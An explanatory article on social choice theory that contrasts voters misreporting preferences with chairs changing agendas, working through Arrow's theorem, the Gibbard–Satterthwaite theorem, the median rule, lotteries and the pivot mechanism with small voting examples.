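# Misreported preferences and changed agendas: two kinds of manipulation in collective choice

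## Preferences, voting rules and agendas

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. It covers elections, committee votes and the passage of bills through a parliament, and economists, political scientists and philosophers work on it. Its modern form began with the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1950 that no method for ranking three or more alternatives can meet all of a short list of conditions that individually look quite mild.

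There are two ways to manipulate a group decision. In strategic manipulation, a voter reports false preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last, while the voting procedure stays the same. In structural manipulation, someone changes which alternatives the group considers or the order in which it votes on them, so the vote itself changes even if every voter is honest. *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (Vannucci, 2022) observes that agenda manipulation has always been a prominent concern in work on collective decisions, yet formal models of how to combine preferences have scarcely ever treated it explicitly.

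### Alternatives and agendas

The admissible set contains every alternative that could be put to the group. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* uses an example from the American Congress of the time, which had three possible policies on federal aid to schools: no aid (x), aid to public schools only (y), and aid to both public and parochial (church-run) schools (z). The admissible set is then {x, y, z}.

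On a given day Congress might consider only some of these alternatives. The subset it considers is the agenda content. If a committee keeps z off the floor, the content shrinks to {x, y}. The agenda structure is the order and grouping in which the alternatives come to a vote. Members could vote between x and y first, then between the winner and z. They could also vote first on whether to give any aid, which sets x against the pair {y, z}, and then on which schools should get it.

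Sources use the word "agenda" differently. *Complexities of Majority Voting* uses it for the specified order in which votes take place. Vannucci distinguishes an agenda's content from its structure, then sets structure aside and uses the word for content alone.

Somebody has to settle the admissible set before anyone can choose an agenda from it. Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure, possibly a democratic one, does this. The assumption is meant to avoid a regress, in which a vote on what is admissible would need its own agenda, and so on.

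### Rankings, profiles and the majority cycle

A preference ranking, technically called a weak ordering, lists the alternatives from best to worse, with ties allowed. It must be complete, meaning that any two alternatives can be compared, and transitive, meaning that someone who finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z also finds x at least as good as z. For example, a member of Congress who wants aid for public schools (y) and is indifferent between the other two policies (x and z) ranks y first, with x and z tied behind it. Three alternatives allow thirteen such rankings, six of them without ties.

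Rankings don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Arrow deliberately left intensity out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

A profile is a list of rankings, one for each voter. With three voters and three alternatives there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible profiles. One of them matters more than the rest:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
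|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

The voters in the schools example all have plausible preferences. Voter 1 could want as little federal spending as possible. Voter 2 favours public schools but would rather fund all schools than none. Voter 3 wants money for parochial schools and prefers no aid to aid that excludes them.

When the group votes on the alternatives two at a time, x beats y by two votes to one, because voters 1 and 3 prefer x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, so y beats z. Voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so z beats x, whereas a ranking would require x to beat z. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters would rather have had another one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this paradox of voting in 1785.

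A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes. The profile above has none, but many profiles have one. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives an example from ancient Rome. A consul had died, perhaps by suicide and perhaps killed by his freedmen, and the Senate had to decide whether to acquit the freedmen, banish them or put them to death. Banishment was the Condorcet winner, because strong majorities of senators preferred it to each of the other two options.

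### From a profile to a decision

A social welfare function is a rule that turns every profile into one complete and transitive group ranking, which may include ties. A social choice function is a rule that chooses one alternative for every profile. For example, given the profile in the table, the rule "copy voter 1" produces the group ranking x, y, z as a social welfare function and chooses x as a social choice function.

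A group can turn a ranking into a choice by taking the top alternative and breaking any tie by a fixed convention, such as alphabetical order. Grossi's definition of a social choice function is looser and lets several alternatives tie for the win. A ranking contains more information than a single choice because it also determines what to choose when some alternatives are unavailable. As Arrow described it, the group orders all the conceivable alternatives once and then, on each occasion, chooses the highest-ranked one available. With the ranking x, y, z, the group chooses x from the full set and y if x is unavailable.

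Three voting rules will be enough to make these ideas concrete.

Under plurality, each voter names one alternative and the one with the most votes wins, so rankings below first place don't count. In the Roman case, the Senate usually voted in stages, first on guilt and then on the punishment, and banishment would have won under that procedure. Pliny, who chaired the session and wanted an acquittal, demanded a plurality vote instead. Acquittal had the largest bloc, about a third of the senators, so it would have won if every senator had voted for his true first choice.

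The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses each voter's whole ranking. With m alternatives, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The group ranks the alternatives by their total points. (Some authors award m points down to 1, which adds the same amount to every total and leaves the group ranking unchanged.) In the table's profile, each of the three alternatives gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so they all tie.

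The Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner. Grossi works through a stylised American presidential election with 100,000 voters, of whom

- 49,000 rank Gore, Bush, Nader, Buchanan;
- 48,000 rank Bush, Buchanan, Gore, Nader;
- 2,000 rank Nader, Gore, Bush, Buchanan;
- 1,000 rank Buchanan, Bush, Gore, Nader.

Gore beats Bush by 51,000 to 49,000 and beats the other two as well, so Gore is the Condorcet winner. Plurality also elects Gore. But Bush is first or second on nearly every ballot, while 49,000 voters put Gore third, so the Borda count gives Bush 246,000 points to Gore's 200,000.

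Legislatures in the Anglo-American tradition generally use sequential majority voting, which specialists call the amendment procedure, to vote on amendments. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) defines it as a series of majority votes on alternatives taken in a given order. The first alternative starts as the provisional winner, and in each later round the provisional winner faces the next alternative. The winner of the last round is the decision. In the three-voter profile, the order x, y, z leads the group to adopt z, because x beats y in the first vote and z beats x in the second.

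A Condorcet winner always wins under this procedure, wherever it is in the order, because it defeats every alternative it faces. The first position is the least favourable because an alternative placed there must defeat all the others in turn. As *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023) points out, that alternative wins only if it is the Condorcet winner.

Many parliaments in continental Europe, including those of Germany, France and Spain, use a different method, the successive procedure. Members vote yes or no on each alternative in a set order, and the first one that a majority prefers to all later ones wins. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) notes that this procedure can reject a Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives a > b > c > d, b > a > c > d and c > a > b > d. Then a is the Condorcet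 winner because it beats each of the others in a pairwise vote. If a is voted on first, however, it fails because only one voter prefers it to all three rivals. If b is next, it wins because two voters prefer it to both c and d.

### Game forms

So far each rule has taken the voters' rankings as its input. In practice a rule receives ballots, which may not match the voters' actual preferences. The concept of a game form distinguishes ballots from preferences. A game form specifies the players, the messages each may send, and the outcome that each combination of messages produces. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, describes it as a game without utilities attached to outcomes.

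Under plurality rule with three voters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, each voter writes x, y or z, so there are 27 possible combinations of ballots. Alternative x wins in 13 of them (when at least two voters write x or all three ballots differ), and y and z win in seven each. The game form consists of the voters, their permitted ballots and the winner for each combination, and does not include the voters' preferences.

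It also contains nothing about which ballot is honest. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, makes the point formally. Write g for the game form and σᵢ for the function that assigns to each possible ranking of voter i the message that honestly expresses it. Under plurality, σᵢ picks out the name of the voter's favourite. The social choice function v that results when everyone is honest is then

v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)),

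where P₁ to Pₙ are the voters' true rankings. A lie is a message other than σᵢ(Pᵢ), and without σ there is no such thing as a lie. Gibbard used this apparatus to prove what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that any non-dictatorial voting scheme with at least three possible outcomes sometimes rewards misreporting.

Changing the agenda changes g. Removing z from the ballot in the plurality example leaves each voter with two possible messages, so there are eight combinations instead of 27. As Vannucci puts it, the standard models treat the agenda as a parameter of the rule, which is the game form, so anyone who manipulates the agenda changes the game.

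### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked which social welfare functions have certain attractive properties. His conditions have changed a little since 1950, when he had no separate Pareto condition and derived it from others. The standard modern version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), concerns a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed, finite number of people, and has five conditions:

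- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile of complete and transitive rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking places x strictly above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person such that, in every profile and for every pair of alternatives, the group strictly prefers x to y whenever that person does.
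- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): for any two alternatives x and y and any two profiles, if each voter ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, then the group ranking of x and y is the same in both.

The definition of a social welfare function already includes unrestricted domain and social ordering. Listing them separately still helps, because pairwise majority voting satisfies the other three conditions and fails only when these two are both required, as the cycle shows.

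IIA is the hardest of the five to grasp in the abstract, and Arrow defended it partly as a protection against agenda manipulation. Suppose that only y moves in the three-voter profile, so that voter 1 now ranks y, x, z, voter 2 ranks z, x, y, and voter 3 ranks y, z, x. Voter 1 still prefers x to z, and the other two still prefer z to x, so IIA requires the group ranking of x and z to stay the same. Pairwise majority voting meets this requirement, since z beats x by two votes to one in both profiles. The Borda count violates it, because x and z tie at 3 points each in the original profile, but moving y leaves z with 3 points and x with 2.

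In Arrow's original wording, if every voter orders the alternatives in a set S the same way in two profiles, the group must make the same choice from S in both. The pairwise version has since become standard.

Arrow's theorem is that no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. The restriction to more than two is necessary because, with only two, no cycle can arise and simple majority voting meets every condition.

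A finite group that keeps the other four conditions must have a dictator. A set of voters is decisive if, for every pair of alternatives, the group adopts any strict preference that all members of the set share. By weak Pareto, the set of all voters is decisive. Grossi's proof, which uses rankings without ties, shows that for any set of voters, either the set or its complement is decisive, but not both, and that the overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive. So when a decisive set is split into two parts, one of the parts is decisive. In a finite group, this splitting can continue only until a single voter is left, and that voter is the dictator.

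## How misreporting preferences differs from changing the agenda

Arrow's theorem is about what a group should do with its members' rankings once it has them. The 1950 paper starts from "known individual tastes", so whether voters would report those tastes truthfully never comes up. Arrow did worry about agendas. He imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings, and argued that the result should not depend on whether the death came before or after polling day. *Strategy-Proof Aggregation Rules in Median Semilattices with Applications to Preference Aggregation* (Savaglio and Vannucci, 2022) reports that Arrow's later book acknowledged that strategic manipulation matters but declined to deal with it, and used the danger of agenda manipulation to argue for IIA.

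Savaglio and Vannucci use game theory to distinguish misreporting preferences from changing the agenda. A person who manipulates strategically takes the game as given, including its players and possible outcomes, and chooses among the available strategies. Manipulating the agenda or the set of players is structural, because "it amounts to a change of the game itself".

The notation for game forms makes this exact, with g for the game form and σᵢ(Pᵢ) for the honest message of a voter i whose true ranking is Pᵢ. Hold the other voters' messages fixed and call them m₋ᵢ. Voter i manipulates strategically by sending a false message s when

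g(s, m₋ᵢ) is better, according to Pᵢ, than g(σᵢ(Pᵢ), m₋ᵢ).

The function g is the same on both sides. In structural manipulation, someone replaces g with a different game form g′. The cleanest cases are those in which every voter is honest before and after the change. Person k then gains if

g′(σ′₁(P₁), …, σ′ₙ(Pₙ)) is better, according to Pₖ, than g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)).

The honest messages need a new symbol, σ′, because a new game may require different messages. For example, a voter whose favourite is no longer on the ballot has to name something else. Person k may be a chair who has no vote.

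### Interventions on the three-voter cycle

In the cycle from the schools example, voter 1 ranks x, y, z; voter 2 ranks y, z, x; and voter 3 ranks z, x, y. Suppose the group votes on x against y and then on the winner against z. To keep the messages simple, suppose also that each voter submits a ranking without ties, which a clerk uses to cast that voter's votes in both rounds. Each voter then has six possible messages, which makes 216 combinations.

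Honest voting in this order elects z, voter 1's last choice. But if voter 1 reports the ranking y, x, z, then y beats x in the first round and z in the second, both times with the support of voters 1 and 2. Voter 1 gets their second choice instead of their third by casting one false vote, for y against x.

Neither of the other voters can gain by lying. Voter 3 already gets their first choice, z. Voter 2 would prefer y, but voters 1 and 3 eliminate it in the first round whatever voter 2 does. Voter 1's lie hurts voter 3 the most, because it changes the outcome from voter 3's first choice to their last. Voter 3 can't undo this because voters 1 and 2 outvote them in both rounds.

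A chair can change the outcome even when every ballot is honest. If the chair reverses the order, y beats z in the first round and x beats y in the second, so x wins. Each voter can still submit any of the same six rankings, and there are still 216 combinations, but the winner changes in exactly 12 of them, the ones that produce a majority cycle. In the other 204 there is a Condorcet winner, which wins in either order. In a cycle, the alternative that enters last wins, so a chair who can choose any order can make any of the three win.

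The chair could also drop an alternative. The group chooses x without z, and y without x. Without y, it still chooses z, because z beats x. A chair who wants y can therefore drop x and get the same result that voter 1 got by lying.

The two kinds of manipulation can also work against each other. A chair who wants z will put it last, but voter 1 can respond with the false ranking and change the result to y. A chair who expects this response does better to put x last. With the order y, z, x, honest voting would elect x, which voter 2 likes least. Voter 2 can prevent this by voting for z against y in the first round. Then z also beats x, and the chair gets z.

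### Who can act, what they must know, and what stops them

Any voter can misreport, although in a given profile perhaps only one voter, or none, would gain by it. Changing the agenda requires some authority over the procedure, which may belong to a chair, a committee that drafts the list of options, or a candidate who can withdraw (known as strategic candidacy).

A voter who lies needs fairly detailed knowledge of the other voters' preferences. Suppose voter 1 is wrong about voter 2, who in fact ranks y, x, z. Honest voting would elect x, voter 1's favourite, because x would beat y in the first round and z in the second, but if voter 1 lies, y wins. So voter 1 needs to know whether voter 2 prefers x or z.

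The chair can manage with less information. The chair needs to know only that a majority prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z and a majority prefers z to x, and an opinion poll could supply all three facts without revealing any individual's ranking. But if the voters may lie in response, the chair also has to predict their lies, and the poll is not enough for that.

The remedies differ because preferences are private and agendas usually aren't. No one can penalise voter 1 for submitting y, x, z, a legitimate ballot that some honest voters would cast. The remedy for misreporting therefore has to be in the voting rule itself. Savaglio and Vannucci describe voters' attitudes as "nonverifiable" and conclude that a reliable procedure should be strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting. Changes to the agenda are generally made in the open, so a constitution can specify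 who sets the order of votes, require a lottery, or let members appeal against the chair's decision.

Preventing one kind of manipulation does not prevent the other. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategy-proof, since voting for the alternative you like less can only help it win. Yet a chair who chooses which two alternatives to put to the three voters can choose the winner: x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, or z from {x, z}. Conversely, if a constitution permanently fixed the alternatives and the order x, y, z, voter 1's lie would still work.

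A well-chosen rule can still remove part of the agenda problem. Vannucci points out that the order of votes does not matter if the group's preferences are transitive, because every order then leads to the top-ranked alternative. Removing that alternative from the agenda can still change the decision, so transitivity protects against changes to the agenda's structure but not its content.

### Riker's classification and the one in computer science

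The American political scientist William Riker studied manipulation from the politician's point of view. He coined the word "heresthetic", from the Greek for choosing, to name the art of setting up a decision so that you win. He used historical cases to illustrate the three forms he distinguished: strategic voting, agenda control, and the introduction of new issue dimensions.

Riker's strategic voting largely coincides with strategic manipulation, though it also includes logrolling, in which members trade votes across different bills. His agenda control is a form of structural manipulation, and he saw it as starting very early. McLean (2002), in *William H. Riker and the Invention of Heresthetic(s)*, quotes his account of the "feasible set", the things people talk about as possible subjects for group decision. Riker called it a "misty swamp" from which politicians form the set of issues that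 the group considers. Vannucci's admissible set is much tidier, since a separate procedure fixes it in advance.

Introducing a new issue dimension fits the game-form definitions less well. Suppose that at first everyone judges the three school policies by how much money they would spend. Voters 1 and 2 have the same rankings as before, but voter 3, who wants to spend as much as possible, ranks z, y, x. Then y is the Condorcet winner and the order of votes does not matter. A supporter of z now asks whether it is fair to exclude parochial schools. Voter 3 decides that no aid would be better than aid that leaves them out, and switches to z, x, y. This creates the cycle, and z wins because it comes last in the order.

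Voter 3's ranking has changed, although the model takes rankings as fixed. Nobody has lied, and the alternatives, the order and the electorate are the same. Riker would say that voter 3's underlying values are also the same, but that a different value now affects the decision. A model that starts from rankings of x, y and z can't represent this. If the new issue arrives with a new proposal, such as an amendment on parochial schools, the list of alternatives also changes and the manipulation is structural in the ordinary way.

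Voter 3 could have achieved the same result dishonestly. A voter who cares only about spending, and whose true ranking is z, y, x, can report z, x, y and get z instead of y. A Condorcet winner therefore protects honest voters against a chair who changes the order of the votes, but it doesn't stop a voter from creating a false cycle.

Cycles are central to Riker's view of politics. Nurmi (1983) writes in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession* that Riker regarded disequilibrium, strategic voting and agenda manipulation as the pervasive features that determine political change. In the three-voter cycle, disequilibrium means that whatever the group decides, some majority would overturn it, so someone always has a reason to reopen the question and enough votes to win.

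Computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies collective decisions, distinguishes three kinds of interference. "Manipulation" means that voters misreport their preferences. "Control" means that an organiser adds or removes candidates or voters, or changes how they are grouped. "Bribery" means that an outsider pays voters to change their ballots. Much of the research is about how hard it is to compute a successful intervention of each type.

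Agenda manipulation is not "manipulation" in this narrow sense, which can be confusing. The chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses the word only as a technical term for strategic misreporting, and separately gives reasons for thinking misreporting undesirable. That caution is sensible, because Voter 1's lie replaces z with an alternative that two of the three voters prefer.

Here is how the classifications sort six interventions on the original cycle, starting from the order x, y, z and honest ballots:

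| Intervention | Winner | By game form | Riker | Computational social choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 hands in y, x, z | y | Strategic | Strategic voting | Manipulation |
| The chair reverses the order | x | Structural | Agenda control | Control |
| The chair drops x | y | Structural | Agenda control | Control |
| An organiser adds two voters who rank y, x, z | y | Structural | No separate class | Control |
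| An outsider pays voter 2 to hand in y, x, z | x | Neither | No separate class | Bribery |
| A speaker convinces voter 1 that y is better than x | y | Neither | Rhetoric | No class |

### Hard cases

Changing the electorate is structural because the players are part of the game form. If two voters who rank y first, x second and z third join the electorate, y beats x by three votes to two and z by four to one. It becomes the Condorcet winner, so the chair can no longer affect the outcome by choosing the order. Abstention is a borderline case because it produces the same count as removing the voter from the register. An official who removes a voter changes the game. But if the rules allow abstention, a voter who stays at home in the hope of a better result is using one of the moves available in the game, so the manipulation is strategic.

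Bundling two questions into one is also a structural change, even though the possible decisions stay the same. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives a court example based on work by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must find for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it, and otherwise for the defendant. The first judge believes there was a contract but no breach. The second believes there was no contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have breached one. The third believes there was both a contract and a breach.

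If the court votes on the two questions separately, a two-to-one majority on each question finds that there was a contract and that it was breached, so the plaintiff wins. If it votes only on the verdict, the defendant wins by two to one. The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, but the game form is different. Each judge has four possible ballots when the questions are separate and two when the only question is the verdict, and the rule for turning ballots into a verdict also differs.

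Whoever chooses the voting format affects how much the judges can gain by lying, as well as the result under honest voting. When the court votes on each question separately, the first judge, who thinks the defendant should win, can falsely deny that there was a contract. Only the third judge then affirms the contract, so the defendant wins. A single vote on the verdict offers no such opportunity.

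Paying voters is harder to classify. Suppose an outsider who wants x pays voter 2 to submit the ballot y, x, z, which places x above z. Then x beats y in the first round and z in the second. Voter 2's ballot is false, but x is voter 2's last choice, so voter 2 has not gained in the sense required by the definition of strategic manipulation. The outsider has gained but has no ballot to falsify. The game form is also unchanged, since the players, the permitted ballots and the winner for each combination of ballots stay the same. The bribe changes what voter 2 gets for submitting a particular ballot. One could model this by adding the outsider as a player and money to the outcomes. In this larger game, voter 2 may well prefer "x and a payment" to "z and no payment", and offering a bribe is one of the outsider's moves.

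Persuasion changes a voter's true ranking. If a speaker convinces voter 1 that aid to public schools is better than no aid, voter 1 will sincerely submit y, x, z. Voter 1 submitted the same ballot as a lie, and it elects the same winner in the same game, so nobody could tell from the ballots whether voter 1 had lied or been persuaded. A definition of strategic manipulation therefore has to refer to true preferences as well as to messages and outcomes. Persuasion may also be dishonest, but the dishonesty is then in what the speaker tells the voter and has nothing to do with the voting rule.

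### The boundary of the game

The bribery case leads to the main objection, that the whole distinction depends on where the modeller decides the game begins and ends. Gibbard's definition, as Vlek quotes it, makes the outcome depend on individual actions "of some specified sort", so someone has to specify which actions count.

Suppose the three members of the schools committee vote first on the order and then on the policies. If a modeller includes only the policy votes, changing the order replaces one game with another. If the modeller also includes the first vote, there is a single game, and choosing the order is a move within it. Vannucci builds models of the second kind, in which participants propose agendas as well as submit rankings. Savaglio and Vannucci concede that separating the two kinds of manipulation in practice is not always easy, or even possible, and give strategic candidacy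 as an example.

The objection is right that no act is strategic or structural in itself. Once someone has written down a game form, though, it determines which acts are strategic and which are structural, and making the game larger always leaves something outside it. In the schools committee, someone still had to decide that there would be a vote on the order, who could take part in it and which policies were admissible. The usefulness of the distinction probably depends on the institution. A parliament's standing orders specify fairly precisely which actions belong to the vote and who controls the rest. In an informal committee, where anyone can suggest a new option or ask for another vote at any time, the modeller has much less basis for classifying actions.

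## Misreporting preferences when the alternatives are fixed

Suppose the rules fix both the options and the voting procedure, so a voter controls only their own ballot. Under the Borda count, a voter can still get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

Voter 1 ranks four alternatives in the order x, y, z, w. Voters 2 and 3 rank them y, x, z, w. With four alternatives, a first place is worth 3 points.

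| Ballots | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 1 submits x, z, w, y | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Voters 2 and 3 also lie and submit y, z, w, x | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Voter 1's lie changes the winner from y to x. Voter 1's honest and false ballots both rank x above y, and differ only in where they place y relative to z and w. The lie therefore works only because the Borda count violates IIA. If the other two voters lie in the same way, z ties for first place, even though all three voters prefer both x and y to z.

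Grossi reports that the French Academy of Sciences, of which Borda was a member, experimented with the rule and dropped it because of this weakness. Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that the trouble is not peculiar to Borda. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

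- The set of voters is finite, and both the voters and the alternatives stay the same from one profile to the next.
- There are at least three alternatives, and each of them wins for some profile.
- A voter may have any ranking without ties.
- The rule uses nothing but the submitted rankings. It always picks exactly one winner and never uses chance.

Under these assumptions, a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's first choice always wins. If some alternatives can never win but three or more can, the winner is the dictator's favorite among those that can. Conversely, every dictatorship is strategy-proof, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot affects the outcome.

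The theorem does not hold when there are only two alternatives. Grossi shows that if the number of voters is also odd, majority voting is the only strategy-proof rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, and treats both alternatives alike.

Gibbard proved a broader result about game forms. A strategy is dominant if it serves a player at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other players do. If a game form gives every player a dominant strategy for every possible preference, then either one player controls the outcome or there are at most two possible outcomes. Replacing rankings with grades, scores or several rounds of voting therefore doesn't rule out manipulation.

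### A proof from Arrow's theorem

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat 2018) proves the theorem directly by showing that any group able to force its common first choice contains a smaller group that can do the same. Gibbard instead derived it from Arrow's theorem. His proof is short for readers who already know Arrow's theorem, and it also explains the link between strategy-proofness and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

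Let f be a strategy-proof rule that satisfies the assumptions above.

1. A winner that loses no ground still wins. Suppose a wins, and one voter then changes their ballot so that everything that was below a is still below it. If b won after the change, there would be two possibilities. If the old ballot ranks b above a, a voter whose true ranking is the old ballot gains by submitting the new one. If the old ballot ranks a above b, so does the new one, and a voter whose true ranking is the new ballot gains by submitting the old one. Both contradict strategy-proofness, so a still wins. Changing the ballots one at a time extends this to any number of voters.

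2. If every voter ranks a first, a wins. By assumption a wins for some profile. Move a to the top of every ballot in that profile, then rearrange the other alternatives in any way. By step 1, a still wins. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses the same argument.

3. If every voter ranks a above b, b does not win. Suppose b did win. Move a to the top of every ballot. Since a was already above b, b has lost no ground and still wins. But by step 2 the winner is now a.

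4. The rule f contains a hidden group ranking. For any profile and any two alternatives x and y, move x and y into the top two places on every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them. By step 3 either x or y wins. Let the group rank the winner of this test above the loser. By step 1, the order of the alternatives further down makes no difference, so the group ranking satisfies IIA. By step 2, it satisfies weak Pareto. It also has no cycles. Suppose the group ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. Move all three into the top three places on every ballot, keeping their order. One of them wins, say x. Now move y down to third place on every ballot. Again x has lost no ground and still wins, so x beats z in the test, which contradicts the cycle. The argument is the same if y or z wins.

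5. By Arrow's theorem the group ranking has a dictator. Suppose the dictator's first choice is b but f picks a different alternative, a. Move a and b into the top two places on every ballot, keeping their order. Then a still wins, so the group ranks a above b. But the dictator ranks b above a, so the group must too. This contradiction shows that f always picks the dictator's first choice.

The alternatives never change in this proof. "Moving y down" means considering a different profile of rankings of the same set, so y remains available.

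### The median rule

The main ways around the theorem each drop one of its assumptions. The most productive has been to drop the assumption that voters may rank the alternatives in any order.

The economist Duncan Black studied alternatives that lie along a line, such as sums of money. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has one best point, the peak, and of any two points on the same side of the peak prefers the one closer to it. The voter may rank two points on opposite sides of the peak either way. All voters must agree on the order of the points along the line, though not on which is best.

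Suppose five committee members are setting a budget, in millions, and their peaks are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Each reports a peak, and the rule picks the median, 5. The member whose peak is 9 would like to spend more, but any report of 5 or above, even 100, leaves the median at 5. A report below 5 lowers the budget. For instance, a report of 4 makes the median 4.

Taking the mean would give very different results. The mean of the honest reports is 5.4, and a report of 100 raises it to 23.6. That overshoots 9 by so much that a member who wants the outcome close to 9 would regret the lie. A report of 27 would bring the mean to exactly 9.

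In general, a voter whose peak is the median already has the best outcome. A voter whose peak is above the median can change the result only by reporting a number below the median, which moves the result further from their peak. The reverse holds for a voter whose peak is below the median. With an even number of voters, there are two middle peaks, and the rule is still strategy-proof if it always takes the lower one.

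When the number of voters is odd, the median peak is also the Condorcet winner. In the example, the members at 2, 3 and 5 prefer 5 to anything higher, and those at 5, 8 and 9 prefer it to anything lower. Black showed that majority voting then produces a transitive ranking of all the points. The three-voter cycle from the schools example can't arise, because each of its alternatives is somebody's last choice, and nobody ranks the middle of three points on a line last.

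Whether misreporting works depends on the form of the ballot as well as on voters' preferences. In the schools example, one voter created a false cycle by swapping their second and third choices. That swap is impossible under the median rule, because voters report only their peaks. The honest peaks in the example are x, y and z, so the median is y, and no report by that voter can change it to z.

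The median belongs to a family of strategy-proof rules. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that if each of n voters reports only a peak, every strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike takes the median of the n reported peaks and n + 1 numbers, called phantom voters, that the designer fixes in advance. If the rule must also never pick a point when everyone prefers another one, n − 1 phantoms are enough.

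For five voters that means four phantoms. Two at each end of the line cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Putting all four at 4 protects a status quo of 4 million. The nine numbers are then 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and their median is 4. The budget moves only if all five members want to move it in the same direction.

Single-peakedness is a demanding condition, but preferences over budgets, tax rates and the location of a facility along a road may come close to meeting it. Savaglio and Vannucci apply a version of it to outcomes that are whole rankings.

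Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies strategy-proofness, IIA, the Pareto principle, decisiveness, and equal treatment of voters and of alternatives. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out any such rule when every ranking is possible, so their result must also be about restricted preferences.

### Weaker equilibria, lotteries and payments

Strategy-proofness requires that reporting preferences honestly be best for each voter, whatever the others do. A designer could instead settle for a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots where no voter can gain by changing only their own ballot.

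Grossi's example uses plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking and three voters who rank a, c, b; b, c, a; and c, b, a. If everyone votes honestly, each alternative gets one vote and a wins the tie, although voters 2 and 3 both rank it last. If voter 3 switches to b, then b wins, and no voter can gain by changing their vote alone. If voter 2 switches to c instead, c wins, and that is also an equilibrium. Voters 2 and 3 cannot work out from the equilibria alone which of them should switch, and if both do, a wins again.

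The damage from such lying varies between rules. Grossi cites research on elections in which voters start from honest ballots and take turns switching to their best reply. Under plurality, the eventual winner is guaranteed to be the honest first choice of almost as many voters as the original winner. The guarantee for the Borda count is much weaker.

A strong equilibrium is harder to reach because it requires that no group of voters can gain by changing its ballots together. Packel reports in *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules* that rules which treat all voters alike may become possible when strong equilibria replace dominant strategies. He adds that other ways of weakening the requirements tend to leave rules that are very indecisive or undemocratic. Any equilibrium approach also requires voters to predict one another's ballots, which strategy-proofness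 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Lotteries can make honest voting a dominant strategy without a fixed dictator. One method draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then honesty is best for the voter. In the Borda example, this method elects x with probability 1/3 and y with probability 2/3. Another method draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the same example, it elects y with probability 1/2, x with probability 1/3 and z with probability 1/6.

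Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, called a scheme unilateral if only one voter can affect the outcome and duple if only two fixed alternatives can win. As *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains, he proved that every strategy-proof lottery scheme is a random mixture of these two kinds. If the scheme must also be Pareto efficient, it must be a random mixture of dictatorships. The random pair is not Pareto efficient because it sometimes elects z even though everyone prefers x.

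Drawing a dictator at random is fair in one sense, but it can rule out an excellent compromise. If a hundred voters each have a different first choice but all have the same second choice, that second choice never wins.

Payments open another way out. In the pivot mechanism, which the economist Edward Clarke published in 1971, voters report what each alternative is worth to them in money, and the alternative with the highest total wins. A voter whose report changes the winner pays the loss this causes to the others. Here are possible values for the three voters of the cycle:

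| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Voter 3 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 70 |

Here x wins. Without voter 1, z would have won and been worth 70 in total to the other two voters, whereas x is worth only 20 to them. Voter 1 therefore pays the difference of 50 and has a net gain of 10. The other two pay nothing because x would still win if either one were absent.

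Voter 3 could make z win by claiming that it is worth 65, but would then have to pay 40, the amount by which the others prefer x to z. That leaves 50 − 40 = 10, less than the 20 that voter 3 gets from x by being honest. In general, if we take the others' reports at face value, a voter's net benefit is the true total value of the winner minus an amount that the voter can't influence. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise this net benefit.

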